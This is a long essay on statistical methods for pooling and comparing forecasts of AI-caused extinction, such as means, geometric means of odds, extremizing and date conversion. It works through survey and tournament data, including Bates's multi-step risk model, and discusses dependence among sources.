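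*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes combination rules that anyone can apply from customized ones that need data on past performance. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, so any weights given to forecasters would have to reflect their skill on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, that skill had no clear relation to people's estimates of long-run risk.

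Extremizing is a correction that you make after pooling, by raising the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, write it in terms of the pooled probability:

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

Raising the odds to a power greater than 1 moves every probability away from 50%. With a power of 1.5, the geometric mean of odds for the five forecasts falls from 2.7% to 0.5%. The correction is for groups whose members each know something different and stay too close to 50% because they know they lack the others' information.

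| Rule | 0.1%, 0.5%, 3%, 10%, 50% | 0.0001%, 0.5%, 3%, 10%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Mean, with triple weight for the person who said 0.5% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Median | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with *a* = 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.06% |

In the last column, the lowest forecast changes from one in a thousand to one in a million. The mean hardly changes, because both numbers are negligible compared with 50%, but the geometric mean of odds falls by almost three quarters. The highest result is 27 times the lowest in the first column and more than 200 times the lowest in the second.

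### Why elections are easier

Suppose five people give a candidate a 45%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 70% chance of winning. The median and the trimmed mean are 55%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds are both 56%, and extremizing the geometric mean raises it to 59%. A campaign manager would act much the same on any of these numbers.

The rules agree here because odds and probabilities behave similarly in the middle of the scale. In simulations with ten forecasters whose answers mostly fell between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differed by at most three percentage points. When the answers ran from 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference reached 18 points. Near zero, two people's odds can differ by any factor even when their probabilities differ by less than one point.

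The effect of the pooling rule depends on disagreement among forecasters as much as on the rarity of the event. If five astronomers all put the chance of an asteroid impact between 0.0002% and 0.0004%, every rule except extremizing gives about 0.0003%. Forecasts of extinction from AI are a problem for pooling because many people consider it very unlikely and others don't. On the Metaculus question about extinction within five years of AGI, the median was 1% and the mean was 13.2%.

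### Answers of exactly 0%

A forecast of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero. The geometric mean of odds is then 0% even if the other four people all said 50%. Similarly, a single forecast of 100% makes the result 100%, but if one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined.

The usual fix is winsorizing, which means replacing the most extreme answers with less extreme ones, such as turning every answer below 0.1% into 0.1%. But the floor then largely determines the result. If the lowest of the five forecasts is 0%, the geometric mean of odds is 2.7% with a floor of 0.1%, 1.7% with a floor of 0.01%, and 0.7% with a floor of 0.0001%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found many answers of 0% or 100% in Grace's 2023 data and decided that winsorizing was too subjective for a headline figure.

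Most people who enter 0% probably mean "too small to bother with", and an organiser who can still reach them should ask for a number. Otherwise, the median is the safest choice because it stays the same whether these people's answers are recorded as zero or as any other value below the median. The mean can also include zeros. Anyone who prefers to combine odds should replace the zeros with a small minimum probability and publish the results for several choices of that minimum.

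### The case for the mean

Suppose that one of the five forecasters is right and each is equally likely to be the one. There is then a one-in-five chance that the risk is 0.1%, the same chance that it is 0.5%, and so on up to 50%. Multiplying each risk by its chance and adding the results, as the laws of probability require, gives 12.7%, which is the mean of the five forecasts. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

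The choice of averaging method can change a decision. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 2%, and two equally credible advisers put the risk at 10% and 0.1%. The mean is about 5%, which justifies the precaution, but the geometric mean of odds is about 1%, which does not. If the second adviser now says one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds drops to 0.001%, far below the threshold. It is hard to see why the second adviser's extra confidence should override the first adviser, who is as credible as before and still says 10%.

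The geometric mean of odds has an advantage over the mean of probabilities when a very confident forecaster has inside information. Suppose one adviser says 10%, and a second, who has inside information, says either one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. The difference between those two answers is valuable evidence, but the mean is about 5% in both cases, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1% to 0.3%. The choice of method therefore depends partly on whether very confident people tend to know more than others.

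For extinction from AI, the assumption behind the mean seems closer to the truth. The sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 collaboration knew each other's arguments and still held conflicting views of the future, at most one of which can be right. The mean is still hard to use, because it depends on how many people from each group the organisers invite. With half the forecasters at 20% and half at 0.12%, the mean is about 10%, but with one in ten at 20% and the rest at 0.12%, it is about 2%.

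### The case for odds

The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that the pooled forecast changes with new evidence as one consistent person's forecast would. Suppose two forecasters say 50% and 10%. Their odds are 1 and 1/9, and the geometric mean is 1/3. They then learn of evidence that both consider twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each doubles their odds, to 2 and 2/9. The geometric mean of the new odds is 2/3, twice the old one, so the result is the same whether the forecasts are pooled before or after the update.

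The mean fails this test. Pooling first gives 30%, which the evidence raises to 46%. Updating first gives 67% and 18%, which average 42%.

One objection is that the evidence also bears on the forecasters' credibility. The person who said 50% considered that evidence more likely to appear than the person who said 10% did, by a ratio of 1.5 to 1.1, and so deserves more weight when it appears. If you weight the new probabilities in that ratio, their mean is 46%, the same as when you pool first. Defenders of the mean say that it handles evidence well if you keep adjusting the weights, and that the geometric mean of odds passes the test only because it treats everybody as equally credible whatever happens. They are right about the arithmetic, but few organisers can calculate the weights in practice, because they don't know how likely each forecaster considered each piece of news.

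Each method of combining forecasts also suits a particular scoring rule. Suppose two forecasts are 10% and 50%, and the alternative to combining them is to pick one at random. Under the Brier score, the mean, 30%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement, lowering the expected penalty by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. Under a logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds, 25%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement, about 0.11. The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.01% from one of 1%, but the logarithmic score treats them very differently if the event happens, so someone who cares about that difference has a reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds.

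### What the tests show

The best evidence for the geometric mean of odds comes from forecasting contests. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the mean or the median, and extremizing improved the scores further.

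Results from 847 resolved Metaculus questions are similar, but the differences are small.

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight for recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized with *a* = 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

*Brier scores; lower is better.*

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule by more than the difference between the best and worst rules. Extremizing made almost no difference to the Brier score, and with equal weights it made the logarithmic score worse. A milder power of 1.5 did better on recent questions, but it was tried only after 2.5 had proved too strong. Some power will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, so a power that worked in hindsight may not work on future forecasts. Metaculus users were clearly underconfident before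 2020 and much less so afterwards, which removes most of the reason for extremizing their forecasts.

Underconfidence may also explain why the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean of probabilities. The geometric mean usually lies further from 50%, so whatever its theoretical merits, it has an advantage when a crowd is underconfident. With the best-fitting power for each method, the two had identical Brier scores on Metaculus questions, and the geometric mean of odds did slightly better on the logarithmic score.

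Extremizing has had mixed results on AI questions. The retired Metaculus Prediction, which extremized and also weighted users by skill, beat the community prediction on yes-or-no questions about AI. But when Metaculus checked 88 questions that asked for a date or a quantity, the Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse, with an average error score of 0.103 against the community's 0.096. On the questions where the community prediction did worst, it had been overconfident, and extremizing made it more so.

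All of these tests used short-term questions with known answers, and most of the forecasts were probably in the range where the rules give nearly the same result. Testing which rule works best for rare, disputed events would require a few hundred questions on which forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 50%. The mean would be right if about 13% of the events happened, and extremized odds would be right if 0.5% did. Nobody seems to have run such a test, and extinction might still differ from the events in it.

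### Extremizing away from what?

Baron and colleagues give two reasons why a pooled forecast may be too close to 50%. The first is that random errors near the ends of the scale mostly go one way. If the best possible forecast is 99%, an error can raise someone's forecast by at most one point but lower it by many, so the mean is too low. This doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the geometric mean of odds.

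The second reason, which applies to all the rules, is that each forecaster holds back because the evidence they haven't seen might point the other way. Suppose everyone in a group says 60%, each with a different piece of evidence. Someone who had seen all the evidence, and knew that every piece pointed towards "yes", could be far more confident than 60%. In a simple model, each forecaster multiplies the logarithm of their odds by a fraction *c*, and raising the pooled odds to the power 1/*c* undoes this. If everyone shrinks the logarithm by a third, *c* is 2/3 and the right power is 1.5.

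The model assumes that people shrink their forecasts towards 50%. That is reasonable for a contest between two candidates, but a person who knew nothing about AI would hardly start from a 50% chance of human extinction. They might start from 1%, or much lower, since few species die out in any given century. A cautious forecaster who starts from 1% and has alarming evidence will say something like 3% when the evidence alone would justify a higher number, so extremizing should raise the forecast.

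For the five forecasts, this reverses the result. The standard extremizing formula in effect assumes that someone with no information would give a probability of 50%. With a power of 1.5, it moves the 2.7% away from 50%, to 0.5%. Stretching the distance from a starting point of 1% by the same factor, on the scale of log odds, gives 4.5% instead. Starting from 10% gives 1.4%.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, support starting from the prior, which is the best estimate before consulting the experts. In their example, US GDP growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The mean of the predictions is about 1.3%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 multiplies the mean's distance from 3% by 1.5, which gives a forecast of 0.5%.

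Neyman and Roughgarden ask how well a rule is guaranteed to do when the person pooling the forecasts doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. Without restrictions on that overlap, no rule can guarantee anything. For example, if two experts each see a separate coin toss, and the event happens if the coins differ, both will always say 50%, although together they know the answer. They exclude such cases by assuming, roughly, that each further piece of information is worth less than the one before. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes this condition as "diminishing marginal returns".

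The benchmark for each rule is an ideal forecaster who has all the experts' information and knows how it fits together. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 20% of the ideal forecaster's improvement over the prior. Averaging the five guarantees 33.6%, and no rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%. Averaging and then extremizing, which means moving the average further from the prior, guarantees 41.2%. The best factor by which to multiply the average's distance from the prior approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

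These guarantees cover the worst case for plain averages and squared errors, and they assume that every expert reasons perfectly from what they know, so they don't show that 1.73 is the right factor for AI risk. Neyman and Roughgarden also show that no single factor is always right, because the right amount of extremizing ranges from none, when all the experts have the same information, to a lot, when their information is independent. People who forecast AI extinction have mostly read the same arguments, and the tournament's participants spent months reading one another's, which is a reason to extremize little or not at all. Baron and colleagues found cases in which the best power was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. A power of 0.75 would raise the 2.7% to 6.4%.

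### Multiply first or pool first?

Many estimates of extinction risk come from a chain of steps. If several people forecast every step, you can pool the answers to each step and multiply the results, or multiply each person's own answers and pool the products. The two methods can disagree badly. Here are three invented forecasters:

| | Someone builds an AI that could take over | People lose control of it | Everyone dies as a result | Product |
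|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 60% | 3% |
| Chloe | 20% | 40% | 50% | 4% |
| Median | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3% |

The median of the products is 3%. Multiplying the three step medians gives 10%, more than twice the group's highest overall estimate. Each forecaster considers at least one step unlikely, but they disagree about which, so the step medians don't reflect the low answers. With other numbers, multiplying the medians can give a result that is too low.

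With means, the order of averaging and multiplying also matters. The mean of the three products is 3%, but the product of the step means is 6.4%. Only the geometric mean of the probabilities, rather than of the odds, gives the same result in either order (2.9% here). With that method, though, the pooled probabilities that an event will and won't happen usually add up to less than 100%.

When individual answers are available, it is better to multiply each person's probabilities before combining the results across people, because one person's answers may rest on shared assumptions. Ana's 5% for the last step, for example, may depend on the kind of AI she had in mind when she gave 80% for the first. This method doesn't work for the Metaculus chain on near-extinction, because different people answered each question.

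### "Dissolving" AI risk

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much the order and the rule can matter. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% if people develop AGI. Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum about a six-step path to catastrophe, adapted from a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The steps include how hard it is to build a safe system, whether unsafe systems will seek power, and whether people could stop them. The path assumes that AGI exists and ends with an out-of-control AGI permanently disempowering humanity.

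Bates then created 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, Bates picked a respondent at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. A little over half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that a single average hides this.

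When all six steps have to happen, one very low answer brings the product close to zero. No high answer can make up for it, because multiplying by 100% at most leaves the product unchanged. If four steps get 60% and the fifth gets 10%, the product is about 1.3% before the sixth step is included.

The method came from work by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe has ten billion civilisations or none besides ours. The average is five billion, but seeing none would be unsurprising because there is an even chance of it. The mean number of civilisations can therefore be misleading. Critics of the essay pointed out that probabilities work differently. If the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, then the risk, given what you know, is the mean, 18%.

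By that reasoning, the headline figure should have been the mean of the synthetic forecasts, 9.65%. If those forecasts represent possible worlds, the overall probability can't be 1.6%, because the one world in twenty with a risk of at least 50% contributes at least 2.5 percentage points by itself. Bates replied that the choice of average was secondary and that the spread mattered more. The spread does matter, but it is a spread of opinions among 42 people. It would be the same whether each of them was sure of their number or had no idea, so we can't use it to estimate how likely we are to live in a low-risk world.

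Other readers objected to mixing different people's answers to create synthetic forecasters. If an optimist gives each of six steps a 10% probability and a pessimist gives each 99%, their own products are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each step's answer at random from one of the two makes only one synthetic forecaster in 64 a pure pessimist and lowers the average to 2.6%. Mixing is harmless only if people's answers to one step are independent of their answers to the others. In Bates's data the answers were somewhat correlated, and the effect was noticeable.

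| What Bates did with the 42 sets of answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiplied | 18.7% |
| Multiplied each person's own answers, then took the mean | 17.3% |
| Took the mean of each step, then multiplied | 9.7% |
| Mixed the answers, multiplied, then took the mean | 9.65% |
| Mixed the answers without the top and bottom 10% for each step, then took the geometric mean of odds | About 7% |
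| Multiplied each person's own answers, then took the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mixed the answers, multiplied, then took the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The same questionnaires give results that differ by a factor of almost twelve. Changing only the final average, from the mean to the geometric mean of odds, lowers the result by a factor of six or more. Mixing has a smaller effect, lowering the mean from 17.3% to 9.65% and the geometric mean from 2.3% to 1.6%. The top result is so high because the typical answer to a single step was well above 50%, and in that range pooling odds gives a higher number than the mean.

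Leaving out the highest and lowest tenths of the answers raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few very low answers accounted for much of the low result. Bates also changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99% to avoid the problem with zeros. As a result, a person who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

A further objection to the six-step model is that it leaves out any route to disaster that skips a step. Some readers thought that AI risk has many routes, all of which humanity has to avoid to survive. A survey that instead listed the things that all have to go right would raise the estimated risk just as strongly. Grossi (2025) makes a related point about "linear" models of risk in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on one such model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Grossi argues that, because of how the model's layers relate to each other, someone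 with no opinion about the separate layers should end up with a higher probability of doom than one might first suggest.

### How processing moved a published date

Adamczewski's reanalysis of Grace's 2023 survey covers when AI will be able to do all human work, but not extinction. It is useful here because it changes the choices behind a published result one at a time.

Adamczewski treats Grace's questions about tasks (a 50% chance by 2047) and occupations (a 50% chance by 2116) as two wordings of one question and combines the answers with equal weight, using the median instead of the mean. The combined forecast is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

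Merging the two questions matters because readers otherwise choose between them. Of seven articles that cited either date, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. In practice, the earlier date had become the survey's result, although the survey contained no reason to prefer it.

The choice between mean and median also had a large effect, especially at the ends of the range. For occupations, the mean probability didn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority gave low probabilities even for the distant future. Forecasts for 2080 and 2100 split into two clusters, near 0% and near 100%. The median stays low while the cluster near 0% is larger and rises quickly once the other overtakes it, so it makes the group look more certain than it is. Adamczewski prefers the median, but with "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

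Another choice is which curve to fit to each person's answers. Respondents had given three points each, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the original analysis fitted a smooth curve that could pass exactly through only two of them. In one case, the fitted curve turned a respondent's 90% into 99.98%. Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, and the pooled result barely changed.

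Adamczewski also used winsorizing to measure how little extreme answers affect the mean. On these data, the mean roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with answers below 10% raised to 10% and answers above 90% lowered to 90%. This may not hold for other questions, but if something similar is true of extinction, where the median answer is 5%, most of the differences among answers below the median have little effect on the mean.

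Adamczewski most firmly recommends showing the range of answers alongside any pooled figure. For full automation by 2048, the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 60%, a range that is more informative than the median of 20%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, goes further and encourages policymakers to express uncertainty in ways that don't require a probability. Someone who needs a single number can at least calculate it under two or three pooling rules. If different rules lead to different decisions, the forecasts alone are not enough to choose between them.

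## Combining estimates from different sources

Every pooling rule assumes that people answered the same question, but people surveyed by different sources almost never did. Most of the work of combining published figures therefore comes before any averaging. It consists of matching the events, dates and conditions, and then working out how far the sources depend on one another. Only two or three figures may be left after this, and it may be better not to merge them.

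### Matching the events

The researchers' figures need an update first. In September 2026 AI Impacts published the fourth round of Grace's survey, which researchers had answered in December 2024, so the 2023 results are no longer the latest. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median probability that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. The mean was 18.3%, compared with 16.2% in 2023. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. A quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%, as Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

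The doubling of the median exaggerates the change, since the share of researchers who gave a probability of 10% or more across the three direct wordings rose only from about 47% to 51%.

The last column of the table shows whether a figure can be compared with the others on the same event. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records on public platforms.

| Event | By | Condition | Estimate | Group | Statistic | Asked | Comparable? |
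|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | None | 12% | 30 AI experts, tournament | Median | 2022 | Yes |
| The same | 2100 | None | 2.13% | 88 superforecasters, tournament | Median | 2022 | Yes |
| The same | 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress to 2030 | 2% or 10% | Experts, LEAP | Medians | 2026 | Once the condition is removed |
| AI failure cuts the population by a tenth | 2100 | None | 9% | Metaculus users | Product of two medians | 2025–26 | Roughly |
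| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | None | 3% | 29 AI experts, tournament | Median | 2022 | Yes |
| The same | 2100 | None | 0.38% | 88 superforecasters, tournament | Median | 2022 | Yes |
| Extinction after an AI catastrophe | Catastrophe by 2100 | None | 0.6% | Metaculus users | Product of four medians | 2025–26 | Roughly |
| Superintelligent AI causes extinction | 2100 | None | 5% | Conference participants | Median | 2008 | Roughly, but very old |
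| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | None | 10% | AI researchers | Median | 2024 | Only with Grace's earlier surveys |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | 25% | 59 summit attendees | Median | 2026 | Roughly, with the next row |
| Misaligned AI takes over | 2100 | No earlier catastrophe | 25% | 11 Samotsvety forecasters | Trimmed geometric mean of odds | 2022 | Roughly, with the row above |
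| AI causes extinction | 2036 | None | Over 10% | Evan Hubinger | One person's estimate | 2026 | No, the date is much earlier |
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or vast intangible harm | 2030 | Business as usual | 21.5% | 272 experts | Mean | 2025 | No, the event is far milder |

The last row comes from Saeri and colleagues. Government reports without a probability have no place in the table.

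Hadshar lists the tournament's extinction forecasts in a table beside estimates of 10% from Toby Ord, 5% from Joseph Carlsmith and 0.0005% from a writer called Fodor. The notes explain that Ord meant any destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120. If someone copies the estimates without the notes, experts will appear to disagree about extinction by a factor of 20,000, when some of them were estimating something else.

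You can sometimes convert an estimate for one event into an estimate for another. In the tournament, the median for extinction was 25% of the median for catastrophe among the AI experts and 18% among the superforecasters. Applying those shares to the LEAP experts' estimates of 2% and 10% gives a probability of extinction between about 0.4% and 2.5%. But Metaculus forecasters give only about a 7% chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction, which would lower the bottom of that range to 0.1%. The choice of share affects the result almost as much as the speed of AI progress does.

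The researchers' 10% can't be converted in this way, because nobody knows how much of it is for extinction.

### Matching the dates

The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (11 September 2026) correctly quoted Hubinger's estimate as covering "the next decade", which runs to 2036, but the summary above the article said "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made a similar mistake while criticising the number, by giving the deadline as 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% by 2036 would mean about 4% by the end of 2030.

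That calculation uses the constant-risk conversion. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability P(T) for the next *T* years, and the yearly risk never changes. The chance of getting through all *T* years is 1 − P(T), so the chance of getting through *t* years is that number raised to the power *t*/*T*. The probability for the period you want is therefore

P(t) = 1 − (1 − P(T))^(t/T)

The tournament's forecasts provide a test, because the same people gave probabilities for three dates. Measured from 2022, *T* is 78 years for 2100, and *t* is 28 years for 2050 and 8 years for 2030. LEAP's figures provide another test, with years counted from 2026.

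| Forecast | By 2100 | 2050: formula | 2050: forecast | 2030: formula | 2030: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 12% | 4.5% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.77% | 0.73% | 0.22% | 0.01% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 3% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.31% | 0.02% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.14% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.0001% |
| Catastrophe, LEAP, slow progress | 2% | 0.65% | 1% | 0.11% | 0.08% |
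| Catastrophe, LEAP, rapid progress | 10% | 3.4% | 5% | 0.57% | 1% |

For 2050, the formula works well on three of the tournament's four rows, but its figure for extinction is almost five times the superforecasters'. For 2030, it is much too high on all four rows, giving nearly 4 times the experts' forecast for catastrophe and nearly 400 times the superforecasters' forecast for extinction. In 2022 the forecasters thought AI capable of such a disaster was still some way off, so they gave the first few years much less than an equal share of the risk.

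The LEAP experts' forecasts for rapid progress deviate in the other direction. If AI can outperform the best humans by 2030, the danger starts early, and a constant rate underestimates the risk for both 2030 and 2050. The error therefore depends on when the forecasters expect powerful AI to arrive, so no single correction will work for every group.

Extending a short forecast to a later date is riskier still. If the annual risk stays constant, Hubinger's 10% over ten years becomes 54% by 2100. But he may well think that the next decade is unusually dangerous and that humanity will be fairly safe if it survives, in which case his figure for 2100 could be little more than 10%.

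It is safer to estimate the probability for a date between two published ones. The tournament's AI experts gave a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 and a 12% chance by 2100. If the annual risk is assumed to be constant only between those dates, the chance by 2075 is 1 − √(0.95 × 0.88), or 8.6%. How the risk varies before 2050 does not affect this result, because the 5% already covers that period.

The formula works better for medians than for means. It keeps everyone's answers in the same order, so the median answer is still the median after conversion. With means, it matters whether you convert the answers before or after averaging them. If half of a group is sure of extinction within 100 years and the other half is sure of survival, the mean is 50%. Converting each answer to 77 years leaves the mean at 50%, but converting the mean itself gives 41%. The formula can't convert an estimate without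 a deadline, like the researchers' 10%, because there is no value for *T*.

### Removing the conditions

Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of human extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists this estimate next to Hubinger's and Geoffrey Irving's figure of about 50%, with a note that they rest on different assumptions. To calculate Williams's overall probability, you would also need to know how likely he thinks it is that there will be no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and how likely he thinks extinction is if there is either.

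With only the first of those numbers, you can still calculate limits on the overall risk. Let *c* be the probability of the condition and *p* the risk if it holds. The overall risk is at least *c* × *p*, if there is no risk when the condition fails. It is at most *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*), if disaster is certain when the condition fails. If Williams gave the condition a 60% chance, his overall probability would be between 42% and 82%.

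LEAP's catastrophe forecasts leave a similar gap, because the published highlights have no figure for moderate progress. If that figure is between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress, then without weights for the scenarios, the overall probability by 2100 could be anywhere in that range. Giving slow and rapid progress a 30% chance each, and moderate progress the remaining 40%, narrows the range to between 4.4% and 7.6%. Getting a single number also requires assuming a risk for moderate progress, and anyone reporting that number should state the assumption.

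The tournament's follow-up survey shows the danger of mixing conditional and unconditional answers. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who took part had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, but their median was 1% when they had to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. The AI experts' medians were 2% and 6%. The overall risk must be at least the probability of such AI by 2070 multiplied by the risk if it arrives by then. Taken at face value, the medians therefore imply that the probability of such AI by 2070 is at most about 23% (0.225/1) for the superforecasters and 33% (2/6) for the experts. Yet in the tournament, the same two groups gave median dates of 2060 and 2046 for advanced AI, both before 2070.

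The definitions of advanced AI differed, which may explain part of the conflict. The follow-up question also asked about "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause. The superforecasters had already given 1% to extinction from any cause by 2100, and the experts as a whole 6%. If people read the follow-up question literally, the assumption of advanced AI did not raise their estimates at all. Most probably did have AI in mind, but the comparison is too uncertain to support the claim that this assumption quadruples the risk.

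### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement among four sources is convincing only if they could easily have disagreed, and some of the people who forecast extinction from AI appear in more than one source. All 11 sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had taken part in the tournament, so their estimate of 0.12% does not independently confirm the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%. Murphy and colleagues explain that LEAP's superforecasters come from a pool run by the company Good Judgment, and that most of them earned the title in the same earlier research as the tournament's superforecasters. Some probably took part in both LEAP and the tournament.

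The influence of shared reading on estimates is harder to trace. In *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), Michael Aird, then at the research group Convergence Analysis, wrote that most of his readers had probably seen estimates from the 2008 conference survey, and that those estimates had influenced his own choice of career. The survey had 13 participants, according to a later review. Aird expected Ord's estimates to have the same influence over the next dozen years. In 2022, the tournament's organisers included earlier estimates in their background material, and one participant thought that about an eighth of his group had reused Carlsmith's model with their own numbers.

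*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to Grace's question. Their answer of about 10% matches the median for human researchers in 2024. But the models may be repeating human estimates, since they learned from text that includes Grace's surveys, news stories about them and years of argument on web forums. They also learned from much the same text as one another, so their answers are not 241 independent estimates.

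A formula from statistics shows how quickly such overlap uses up the value of extra sources. If *n* equally reliable estimates have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, four sources are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of sources is ever worth more than two. With a correlation of 0.9, the 241 language models are worth about 1.1. Nobody can measure the correlation for forecasts of extinction, since nobody knows the errors, but people who have read the same books and one another's estimates are unlikely to have a low one.

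It helps to record the source of each estimate before including it, and to give two forecasts by overlapping groups the combined weight of one.

### Deciding who gets a vote

Even when estimates are comparable, their average depends on how they are weighted. The tournament's median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Weighting each person equally gives the 88 superforecasters about three times the total weight of the 29 AI experts, while weighting each group equally gives the two medians the same weight. If each source is weighted equally, the whole tournament counts as one estimate, and the 0.6% from the Metaculus chain counts as another.

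| What counts equally | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person in the tournament | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Each group in the tournament | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Each source, with Metaculus added | 1.1% | 0.8% |

*Calculated from group medians, as if each person had given their group's median.*

Weighting each person equally is hard to defend here, because the size of each group reflects whom the organisers managed to recruit. If they had found 88 experts and 29 superforecasters, the mean would have been 2.4% instead of 1.0%, even with each group's average unchanged. Weighting each group equally avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting the experts into those from universities and those from think tanks would give experts twice the weight of superforecasters.

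You could also give more weight to the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts. Among the top fifth by that measure, the median for extinction was 0.24% for the experts and 0.088% for the superforecasters. The average of those two medians is about a tenth of the 1.7%. But only five AI experts were in that top fifth. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them had spent a long time discussing forecasts with each other.

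The 1.7% figure may not match anyone's actual view. It is more than four times the typical superforecaster's estimate and a little over half the typical expert's. The two groups did not reach it as a compromise either, since Karger and colleagues found that neither group had materially changed the other's view.

Someone who gives each group an even chance of being right should use the average, 1.7%, as their estimate today, but should expect it to change as evidence favours one side. For example, the experts gave about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did to the AI results that came in by 2025. If that counts as evidence for the experts' whole view of AI, their weight rises from 50% to about 72% and the average rises to 2.3%. It is doubtful that it should count, because participants' accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relation to their estimates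 of extinction.

When the reader can use both figures, I would follow Karger's advice and run the calculation once with each.

### Collections, lists and one pooled forecast

The first large attempts to collect the estimates were databases. From 2017 to 2020, SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox gathered estimates of existential risks and recorded the method and evidence behind each one. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, they found no single best method, but complained that researchers often kept citing badly made estimates when better ones existed. Aird then combined their collection with others in a public spreadsheet.

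Aird did not try to calculate an overall figure. He hoped that seeing many estimates would keep readers from relying on the first one they saw, and he offered a blank version of the spreadsheet so that people could write down their own numbers before looking. He also warned that many entries were quick guesses, and that people who estimate existential risks tend to be those who already worry about them. That would bias the average of even a large collection. *Key concepts*, a guide to the databases by CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, advises against combining estimates without carefully reviewing how they might interact.

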